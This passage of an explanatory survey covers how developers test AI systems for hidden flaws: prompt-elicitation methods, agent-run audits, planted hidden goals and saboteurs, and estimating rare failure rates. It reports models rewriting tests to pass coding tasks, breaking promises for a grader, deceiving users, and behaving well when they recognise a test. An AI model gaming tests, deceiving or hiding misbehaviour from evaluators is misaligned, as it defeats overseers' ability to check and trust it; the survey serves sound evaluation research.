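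Some newer methods, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), replace regret with "learnability", which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, but a level it never solves scores 0. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is a problem for levels that are difficult but possible. A level on which a competent policy always ignores the coin would also score 0, so a search for high learnability would miss it.

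An adversary can only use levels it can produce. When no training level was distinguishing, the mouse learned the right goal only if the adversary's edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese anywhere. Giving the adversary such edits is easy in a maze, but in a real system it may require the developers to anticipate which feature of the situation will matter.

The most serious limitation is that regret uses the reward in the new situation, and the reward may be wrong there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they assume it is correct. For the heater controller with the robot arm, tampering earned 490 points a year more than honest heating. Under the written reward, the honest controller therefore has a regret of 490 and the tampering controller has none. A regret search would find rooms where the thermometer is within reach and train the controller to tamper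 with it, and a better adversary would only make this happen sooner.

### Asking people about the disagreements

If the reward can't be trusted in new situations, people can judge the cases where candidates disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn did this for classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Suppose every training picture of a cow has grass in the background and every picture of a camel has sand. A classifier could learn to recognise either the animal or the background, and one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which rule is right.

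The method trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head is trained to classify the training pictures correctly, while a second term in the objective pushes the heads' answers to be statistically independent on unlabelled pictures from the new situation. The term rewards independence rather than disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still be using the same feature. The program then ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads differ, a person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that got the most right.

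In one test, every training picture showed a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, two ordinary networks trained separately got 34.8% right, and the new method got 82.4%. With four labels from the new situation, the new method also beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

However, the rules must differ on some of the unlabelled pictures. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) showed that the mix of these pictures also affects which rules the heads learn. In a toy problem, a variant of the method found the right rule when the misleading feature was unrelated to the label in the unlabelled data. A rival method found it only when the feature's relation to the label was reversed there.

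Later work applies the idea to rewards. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) keeps N possible reward functions and uses them to compare pairs of short recordings of behaviour. If n₊ of the functions rate one recording higher and n₋ rate the other higher, the disagreement score is 4n₊n₋/N². With ten functions, a 5–5 split scores 1, a 9–1 split scores 0.36, and unanimity scores 0. People judge only the pairs that score above a chosen threshold. If all ten functions rate the wrong recording higher, the pair scores 0 and nobody is asked to judge it.

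Comparisons between finished language models also can't reveal a fault that all the models share. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve leading models over 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. Where the models disagreed most, they violated their developers' written specifications 5 to 13 times as often, so disagreement was a good guide to gaps and contradictions in the specifications.

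### Turning known flaws into tests

When developers know how a reward differs from what they want, they can directly build an input where the two conflict. In coding, training often rewards a program for passing tests, while the user wants it to meet a written specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding problems so that they contradict the specification. For example, a problem might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while the altered test requires the function to say that 7 isn't prime. A model can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

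They used a language model to alter the tests, then checked the versions based on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. They discarded a problem if the known correct solution or an empty solution passed its altered test. This removed 8.8% of the problems with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with two contradictory tests.

The models could read and edit the tests, although their instructions told them not to change them and to stop if a test was wrong. On the SWE-bench problems, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases with one changed answer and 54% of cases with contradictory tests. On simpler problems with one changed answer, it cheated in 2.9% of cases. Changing the wording of the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the simpler problems with contradictory tests. On the SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests, letting the model hand a faulty problem to a human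 cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The candidates "pass the tests" and "follow the specification" were therefore not enough, because the same model did either, depending on the wording and the options it had.

Researchers can start from many other known flaws. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models, the networks that score replies during training, and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as biases related to particular models' styles and the order of answers. But a flaw in the reward doesn't guarantee a flaw in the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with planted biases. The policy learned to exploit some of them, such as a preference for self-praise, but in two settings it exploited none. The researchers suspect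 that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those settings for the policy to learn it in time.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a more general candidate, a model that does whatever it thinks its grader rewards. This model behaves like an aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

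The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have moved in the opposite direction.

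The test doesn't separate fitness-seekers from schemers, because both would follow the grader. Putting the preferences in the prompt instead of the training documents would be simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model gave the same answer an aligned model would give, but it reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

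## How are inputs that produce a chosen behaviour found in language models?

Elicitation means searching for inputs that make a language model show a behaviour chosen in advance, such as stating a popular myth as fact, taking on a strange personality, or pursuing a goal that the model denies having. There may be no such input.

There are far too many prompts to try one by one. Models read text as tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. Specifying one of these prompts takes about 166 bits, so Opt could find the best one with as much computation as 166 runs. In practice, researchers have to guess which prompts to try, and their methods differ mainly in where the guesses come from.

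### Exact strings and described behaviour

In string elicitation, the target is one exact response, y. If p(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with y, the task is to find

x* = argmax p(y|x).

For example, y could be "over the lazy dog". The prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" makes this response very likely.

Most behaviours that matter can take many forms. For example, a model can claim in hundreds of ways that red makes bulls angry. Rubric elicitation therefore uses a written description of the behaviour, and a second language model, the verifier, checks whether each response fits it. The verifier has the same role as the checker in Christiano's search, so its mistakes cause the same problems.

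Some prompts produce the chosen response but are uninteresting. For example, "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" only shows that the model can repeat text. Other searches end in gibberish that no user would type. Developers can easily filter out such prompts, and learn little from them about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Many methods therefore also reward prompts for being plausible text, usually measured by the probability a language model assigns them. This reward is a graded version of the program R(x), which excluded temperature histories that no real room could produce.

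The simplest way to get plausible prompts is to sample them. Testers can write prompts by hand, fill in templates, reuse real conversations or ask another language model for suggestions. But if a behaviour appears once in 100,000 conversations, testers will need 100,000 on average to see it once, and the conversations without it give them little idea of which prompts to try next.

### Changing one token at a time

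A more directed approach starts with any prompt and improves it step by step. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced a method of this kind called ARCA. It searches for a prompt x and a response o together, by maximising

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o|x).

Here φ scores how well the pair fits the target behaviour. It might, for example, reward a French prompt with an English response. The second term favours responses that the model is likely to give, and λ sets how much this counts. The search has four steps:

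1. Start with a random prompt and a random response.
2. Pick one position in either of them. Use gradients to estimate how high the total would be with each token of the vocabulary in that position.
3. Compute the exact total for the most promising tokens and keep the best one.
4. Move to the next position. Stop when the model's own most likely response to x is o and φ is high enough, or when the search reaches its step limit.

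The estimate in step 2 avoids most of the computation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an exact comparison would take about 50,000 runs of the model for a single position.

In one test, ARCA searched for prompts that a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 would complete with the name of a given US senator. It succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for an older method of the same type. Some of the prompts exposed factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and completed a prompt about the governor of Florida with the name of Rick Scott, who had already left that office.

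Many of the prompts were gibberish. To get more natural ones, Jones and colleagues added a term for the prompt's probability under the model, and fixed its first few words by hand. When they used a neural network to score how toxic a response was, the search found text that the network scored wrongly, so they switched to a cruder score that rates each token separately.

ARCA failed more than half the time when the target was a specific toxic phrase of three tokens. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, since there may be no prompt that makes a given phrase the model's most likely response, but we can't tell from a failed search whether such a prompt exists.

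### Training a model to write the prompts

ARCA has to run a new search for every response. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead trained an investigator model that takes a response and writes a prompt meant to produce it. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the investigator only has to generate text for each new response.

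A good investigator should write varied and natural prompts that also work. Bayes' rule gives a precise version of this aim:

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) × p(y|x).

The prior, p(x), is the probability of the prompt as a piece of text. The posterior, p(x|y), answers the question "Given that the model produced this response, what was the prompt?" Suppose there were only three possible prompts for "over the lazy dog", with these made-up probabilities:

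| Prompt | p(x) | p(y\|x) | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the sentence about the fox | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.90 | 98.9% |
| A request to repeat the phrase | 10⁻¹² | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| A string of gibberish | 10⁻³⁰ | 1.00 | Almost 0% |

A search that only maximised p(y|x) would return the gibberish, whereas an investigator that sampled from the posterior would nearly always write the start of the sentence and occasionally the request.

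Li and colleagues trained the investigator, q, to maximise

E[log p(y|x)] + β₁ E[−log q(x|y)] + β₂ E[log p(x)],

where the averages are over the prompts that q writes. The first term rewards prompts that work, the second rewards variety and the third rewards plausible text. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, Bayes' rule turns the sum into

log p(y) − KL(q(x|y) ‖ p(x|y)).

This has the same form as the objective for fine-tuning with a KL penalty, with log p(y|x) as the reward, so the best q is again the posterior.

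Li and colleagues began by training the investigator on reversed data, because it is hard to find a prompt for a given response but easy to get a response to a given prompt. For their first experiment, they had the target model (Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters) continue a million passages of web text, then trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. After this stage, the investigator's prompts were on the right subject but often didn't produce the exact response. A rare response may not occur among a million ordinary ones, so the investigator has to extrapolate from responses that the target model gives more often.

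The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches the investigator which of its prompts work. It writes several prompts for the same response, and the program compares them in pairs. In each pair, the winner, x₁, is the prompt that makes the response more probable, and the loser is x₂. Training then maximises

log σ( β log[q(x₁|y) / q₀(x₁|y)] − β log[q(x₂|y) / q₀(x₂|y)] ),

where q₀ is the investigator before this round and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At first q equals q₀, so σ is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, σ rises to 0.8.

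DPO made the prompts work better but also made them more alike. In some runs, the investigator mostly asked the model to repeat the response. The third stage therefore trains a series of investigators and pushes each one away from what the earlier ones wrote. It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that improves a solution by repeatedly mixing in a new one. The reward for the next investigator is

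log p(y|x) − λ log q̄(x|y),

where q̄ is the mixture of all the earlier investigators. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a request to repeat the phrase has a log-probability of −0.1 of working. The earlier investigators write this request 10% of the time, so its reward is −0.1 + 1.15, or about 1.05. A new kind of prompt works less reliably, with a log-probability of −1, but the earlier investigators write it only once in a million times. Its reward is −1 + 6.91, or 5.91, so the next investigator learns to write the new kind. In the experiments, later investigators found prompts that began with a table of facts, or with a heading that led naturally to the response.

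The mixture did better than DPO alone when it could make several attempts. Averaged over 4,096 strings, the log-probability of the best attempt was −0.53 for the mixture, compared with −0.62 for DPO alone and −0.84 after the first stage. Single attempts from the mixture did worse on average than those from DPO alone (−1.15 against −0.92) because they were more varied.

### What an 85% hallucination rate means

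Li and colleagues also used investigators to make Llama-3.1 state common misconceptions. They took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and turned each one into a rubric. One wrong answer was that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. For rubrics, they used one model to write a response that would satisfy the rubric and a second model to write a prompt to elicit it. In early experiments, training a single model on the verifier's score had worked much worse.

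The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each misconception, and the reported hallucination rate of 85% counts only the best of them, so it doesn't mean that Llama-3.1 gets 85% of questions wrong. If the 25 attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% for each is enough for at least one to succeed 85% of the time. Pooling 75 prompts from three investigators raised the hallucination rate to 93%.

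The investigator trained only on reversed data already reached 82%, and DPO and the Frank–Wolfe step added less than four points. The investigator's main ability, writing prompts that lead towards a given response, therefore seems to come from the first stage.

Some of the successes also wouldn't count as hallucinations in the usual sense. For the belief that a vampire's bite can turn people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of someone who has just been bitten. The model replied in a similar style, with details about an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. The response satisfies the rubric, but a reader would probably take it for a story.

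In a second experiment, Li and colleagues looked for odd personas. They took about 3,800 descriptions of behaviour from a psychiatric manual, such as having intrusive thoughts and trying to suppress them with repeated actions. The best of 25 prompts produced a matching response 81% of the time. The model can therefore adopt these personas when given the right prompt, but the experiment does not show how often it would do so with ordinary users.

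### Steering the model's guess about its source

According to one theory, a language model implicitly guesses from a text what kind of source it comes from, then continues as that source would. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to search for prompts without computing gradients through the model.

Their simplest test model only reads and writes 0s and 1s. Every training sequence came from a coin with its own fixed bias, so the model learned to infer the bias from the tokens it had seen. After a prompt of m tokens with h ones, an ideal model of this kind gives the next token a probability of

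(h + ½) / (m + 1)

of being a 1. With no prompt, it writes four 1s in a row 27% of the time. After six 1s, it does so 78% of the time, because the prompt is good evidence of a coin that favours 1.

In general, if the sources are k and a source's continuations earn an average score of μ(k), the score of a prompt z is

J(z) = Σ P(k|z) × μ(k).

The task is then to find a prompt that makes high-scoring sources probable. The method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, works as follows:

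1. Let the model write 5,000 long sequences without a prompt. The share of 1s in each sequence reveals the bias of one possible coin.
2. Compute how well each coin would do on the target behaviour.
3. Choose how often the prompt should contain a 1. Weight each coin by how well it fits such a prompt, and adjust the share of 1s to raise the weighted average score.
4. Turn the result into an actual prompt.

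If the prompt is six 1s, a coin that gives 1s 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.9⁶, or 0.53, while a fair coin gets 0.5⁶, or 0.016. The search therefore only has to reweight a fixed list of coins, which it can reuse for any other target behaviour.

The preparation takes 10 million runs of the model, one for each token in 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens. The researchers compared their method with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard method that swaps tokens as ARCA does. With prompts of 50 tokens, GCG needed at most 816 forward runs per step, so 10 million runs would be enough for about 12,000 steps. Posterior Prefix Tuning therefore saves computation only if people search for many behaviours in the same model.

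Its results were mixed. On the coin model with six-token prompts, both methods found the best prompt for matching a target distribution. On a model in which each token depended on the one before it, the new method did much better than GCG at matching most target distributions. A third task was to produce balanced brackets, with 0 as an opening bracket and 1 as a closing one. With six-token prompts, one version of the new method found the best of all 64 prompts every time. But with 50-token prompts, GCG's prompts produced balanced brackets 61% of the time, while the new method's did so no more than about 2% of the time.

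All of these models had a two-token vocabulary and wrote four-token continuations. In a large language model, the sources would be something like authors or characters, and nobody can list them as a set of coin biases. Baker and colleagues say that real models fit the theory loosely at best. The theory still offers an explanation of the vampire prompt. A frightened first-person account is strong evidence that the text is a horror story, which would continue with more about vampires.

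### Agents that hold whole conversations

Some behaviours appear only after several turns, or when a model has files to read and tools to use. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool for testing for these behaviours. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, such as a financial adviser's assistant discovering that new instructions will soon make it favour risky investments. One language model, the auditor, then simulates the users, files and tools. It talks to the target model over many turns and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A second model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 qualities, including deception and self-preservation.

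In the first large trial, 14 models each went through 111 scenarios with each of five auditors, for 555 conversations per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Many of the scenarios weren't designed to bring out the quality being scored, so the trial's scores aren't failure rates in the usual sense. Anthropic recommends using them only to compare models.

The auditor can also cause the behaviour it is looking for. Early versions pressed the target too hard or asked leading questions. In one experiment meant to test whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions, which reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

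*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one behaviour at a time. The researcher describes the behaviour, and a language model identifies what would count as an example, invents scenarios, holds the conversations and scores them. Bloom then reports how often the behaviour occurred and how severe it was. To test the tool, Anthropic used it to compare ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to behave in one of ten odd ways. Bloom told them apart in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

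### Steering the replies as well as the prompts

Bloom doesn't learn from its failed conversations. BLOOM-WILT, a method from September 2026, adds two kinds of search. On the input side, the auditor has several conversations for each scenario, and sees some of its earlier attempts and their scores before it plans the next. On the output side, the program computes the probability of each possible next token in the target's reply twice, once normally and once with hidden instructions to show the behaviour. It then samples the reply, favouring tokens that are probable in both cases.

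Suppose a user asks why food turns brown in the oven, and the target behaviour is bringing up goblins for no reason. The probability that the next word is "sugars" is 0.3 normally and 0.01 under the hidden instructions. For "goblins", the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.5. If the program multiplied each word's two probabilities, "sugars" would be 6 times as likely as "goblins", down from 300 times. Setting a minimum normal probability excludes words that the unmodified model would almost never use. A minimum of 0.01 would exclude "goblins" here, so the program would have to find a more natural way to bring them up.

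The developers tested eight behaviours on four small models. BLOOM-WILT got higher scores than Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations, with the same amount of computation. They examined one case in detail, in which Qwen3.5-4B encouraged users to harm themselves. The judge's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100%, was as follows:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bloom, one conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
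| Bloom, best of several conversations | 51.0% |
| Better user messages only | 66.2% |
| Steered replies only | 99.5% |
| Both | 100.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from steering the replies. Christiano's third claim concerns only inputs, so the better comparison for it is between 51% and 66%.

The developers point out that the steered replies were quite natural for the unmodified model, which assigned their words higher average probabilities than the words in Bloom's own transcripts. However, a reply whose words are fairly probable on average can still be extremely rare as a whole. If an example of the behaviour depends on ten separate word choices, each with a probability of 2%, the model will produce that example about once in 10¹⁷ replies.

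### Are the examples typical?

Developers who want to understand a rare behaviour need examples that resemble what users would actually see. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested whether existing methods can supply them. If S is the set of replies that show the behaviour, the ideal method would draw each reply y in S with probability

p(y|S) = p(y) / p(S),

where p(S) is the total probability of the behaviour. Ordinary sampling does this perfectly if one discards every reply outside S, but it takes 1/p(S) attempts per example.

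The benchmark compares a method's examples, q, with the ideal, p, in two ways. Forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is large if the method misses common forms of the behaviour, and reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), is large if it produces forms that the model would hardly ever produce. Suppose 90% of a model's unprompted remarks about goblins are jokes and 10% are stories. A method that produces equal numbers of each has a forward KL of 0.37 and a reverse KL of 0.51. A method that produces only stories has a reverse KL of 2.3 and an infinite forward KL. Because forward KL can be infinite, the benchmark caps each reply's contribution to it at 50.

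To find out what the ideal looks like, the researchers generated a billion replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, with 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. They chose behaviours that a simple text search can recognise, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or switching to Chinese characters. Across the 21 final tasks, the probability of the behaviour ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Each method had to produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time.

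None of the methods was accurate while using little computation. Adding a well-chosen instruction to the prompt took little computation, but the resulting examples stopped getting more typical after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning the model on real examples caught up after about a million runs and kept improving. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier research clearly beat this simple fine-tuning.

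One task was to get the model to swear while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", which it does about once in 18,000 replies. Fine-tuning took 3.7 million runs and reached a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3. A selected instruction took only 19,000 runs, but it scored about 25 on both and made the model insult the user instead of explaining the phrase. Changing the model's internal activity scored close to 50 on both and mostly produced nonsense. Ordinary sampling would have found about 200 genuine examples in 3.7 million runs, so anyone who needed only a few dozen could have skipped the fine-tuning.

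The benchmark fixes the prompt and looks for unusual replies, whereas elicitation usually looks for prompts. Xun and colleagues note that the same definition covers both if p describes whole conversations, with a language model playing the user. They did not test Li's investigators or BLOOM-WILT, but they did test mixing a method's word probabilities with the original model's, and BLOOM-WILT does something similar. Mixing made the examples more typical for every method they tried it on. On two models with about 30 billion parameters, the methods that used little compute were far from the ideal. Every method did worse on behaviours that only a language model could judge, such as falsely claiming to have a body, than on simple ones.

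### When a model recognises a test

Invented scenarios can also mislead when the target model notices that they are invented. Anthropic raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. It expected the model's scores to be slight underestimates in extreme or implausible scenarios, such as those about self-preservation, but did not measure this.

To measure the effect, testers would need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of scenarios if it believed they were real, but it recognises 40% of them as tests and behaves well in those. The testers would see misbehaviour in 6% of scenarios. If they could tell which scenarios it had recognised, they could exclude those and recover the 10%. But if the model recognises exactly the scenarios in which it could seriously misbehave, they will see no serious misbehaviour.

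Artificial scenarios can also make a model look worse than it is. In Petri's trials, models sometimes tried to report companies for things the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic concluded that the models were partly following the pattern of the story. Details such as secret memos and a nervous manager suggest how the story should continue, much as the vampire prompt did.

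### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure how much a search misses by planting a behaviour themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team, which doesn't know the flaw, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues introduced such a game in 2025, with a model that had learned to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent with no memory of the answer as often as they like.

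Anthropic built an investigator agent for this game in 2025. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to stick to an early idea. When another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent, a group of ten would include at least one correct answer 75% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that the agents made the same mistakes, or that the program didn't always select the correct finding.

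The 42% also reflects more than searching for inputs. Besides talking to the model, the agent could look inside it and search its training data, and Anthropic found that both of these abilities were key to winning. The researchers had also used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one. A second agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

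A single game can't show how success depends on the flaw or on how it was planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, some models learned from example conversations that showed it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Each model was then trained in one of two ways not to confess.

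An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and 50 transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model begin its reply with chosen words, for many prompts | 51.6% |
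| Chat and a tool that has the model write the user's next message, for many prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

More information didn't always help. With Petri's transcripts, the agent was much better at finding models that defer too readily to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but worse at finding those with a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60). Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes hardly used a helpful tool, couldn't separate its useful results from noise, or saw the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

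The three best tools all use another language model to write a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write the inputs for the same techniques itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. This suggests that it tried too few kinds of prompt.

However, the best results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Plain-text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. It helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and its advantage there largely disappeared after the stronger training against confessing. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw may write another one when asked to continue a text. If a flaw arose by accident in normal training, there would probably be no such documents, so the lower rates seem a better guide to how well these tools would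 work on a real model.

Auditors did better when the flaw was serious and the model did not try to hide it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 test on three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. Unlike AuditBench's models, which were hard to catch because they had been trained in concealment, the saboteurs had no such training.

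## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing?

Anthropic knew that two of the models were harmless, so it could tell that its auditor was right to clear them. Nobody knows beforehand whether a real model misbehaves, so finding nothing could also mean that the search was too weak. How much this result should reassure developers depends on how they chose the inputs.

Suppose testers give a model n random inputs and it doesn't fail on any of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

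(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If testers try a million random inputs and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. A model that fails at a rate of 3 in a million would still fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the limit to one failure per billion uses, the testers would need about three billion samples without a failure.

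The samples have to be independent. If the million tests consist of 10,000 prompts with 100 replies each, and some prompts always cause a failure, the testers have made only 10,000 independent tests for such prompts, so their limit on the share of these prompts is 3 in 10,000. The checker also has to detect failures. If it misses half of them at random, the limit doubles.

### When an optimised search fails

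A search that deliberately looks for failures is far more likely to find one than random sampling is, but the formula doesn't apply if the search finds none. Suppose a local search for the heater controller's fault gets stuck in all of a million attempts. This rules out the histories it tried, but puts no limit on the share of other histories that would cause the fault, because the search didn't choose histories at random. Only a complete search, by Opt or a verifier, rules out every input in the region it covers.

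A failed search can still be evidence if we know how often it succeeds when there is something to find. Anthropic's parallel agents found a planted goal in 42% of attempts. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and the same agents find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) = 0.06.

If the agents found 99% of hidden goals, the probability that the search had missed one would fall to 0.001. However, success rates on planted flaws varied greatly with how the researchers planted them, so nobody knows which rate applies to a flaw that arose by accident.

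Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimised searches can miss a behaviour because they search the wrong kind of input or get stuck, and can also find examples too rare to come up in use. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, address the problem of rare examples by searching for categories of user query instead of exact prompts. A category can be broad enough to turn up in real use and still specific enough to cause failures reliably.

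### When the inputs change

The sampling limit applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves on half of the messages that mention a certain software update, and one test message in a million mentions it. The failure rate in testing is then one in two million, and a test of a million messages has a 61% chance of finding no failures. If the update comes out and one message in 1,000 mentions it, the failure rate rises to one in 2,000, which means 500,000 failures in a billion uses.

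If the testers know that no input will become more than c times as probable as it was in testing, they can multiply their limit by c. Here c is 1,000, so the limit rises from 3 in a million to 0.3%, which covers the new rate. But c can be enormous if attackers choose the inputs, or if the model behaves well until its inputs contain signs that testing is over.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a range of test inputs wide enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive in use. Developers would need to define catastrophe so strictly that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident. If the wide range makes real inputs a trillion times rarer than they are in use, the estimate also has to be accurate for probabilities far below one in a trillion, which are too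 small to measure by sampling.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate such probabilities on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They fed each model eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, with every token drawn independently. They counted it as a failure when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target. They used 4.3 billion samples per model and kind of text to pick targets with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times per estimate, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

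Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for having done so:

P(failure) = E over x from q of [ (p(x)/q(x)) × F(x) ],

where p(x) is the input's original probability and F(x) is 1 if it causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only failing input has an original probability of one in a billion, and q picks it one time in ten. Each time it comes up, it counts for 10⁻⁹/0.1, or 10⁻⁸. It comes up in a tenth of samples, so the average is the correct 10⁻⁹.

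One version finds a good q by raising the probability of each token separately, according to how much that token tends to increase the target's score. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens. It is designed to visit each input in proportion to p(x) exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score and a lower T gives more weight to high scores. The formula for fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same form, with replies in place of inputs.

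Activation extrapolation can estimate a model's failure rate without finding a failing input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the numbers in its last layer, and estimates how often those numbers would reach the region that produces the target output. The simpler of two versions fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The better version splits each record into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 records into 4.3 billion. If a failure needs an unusual value in both parts, and each occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the records contain six or seven of each. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations then have both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. If one unusual value makes the other 100 times as likely, the true probability is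 one in a million, and the original records would probably contain no example of the two together.

Wu and Hilton measured errors with a loss of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The average losses were as follows:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
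|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, though even its best average losses are close to the loss from a tenfold overestimate. More samples improved the recombining method only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling, so its assumption of independence must be making it less accurate.

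Importance sampling can't help when failing inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output bits as random gives a sensible estimate of the chosen output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

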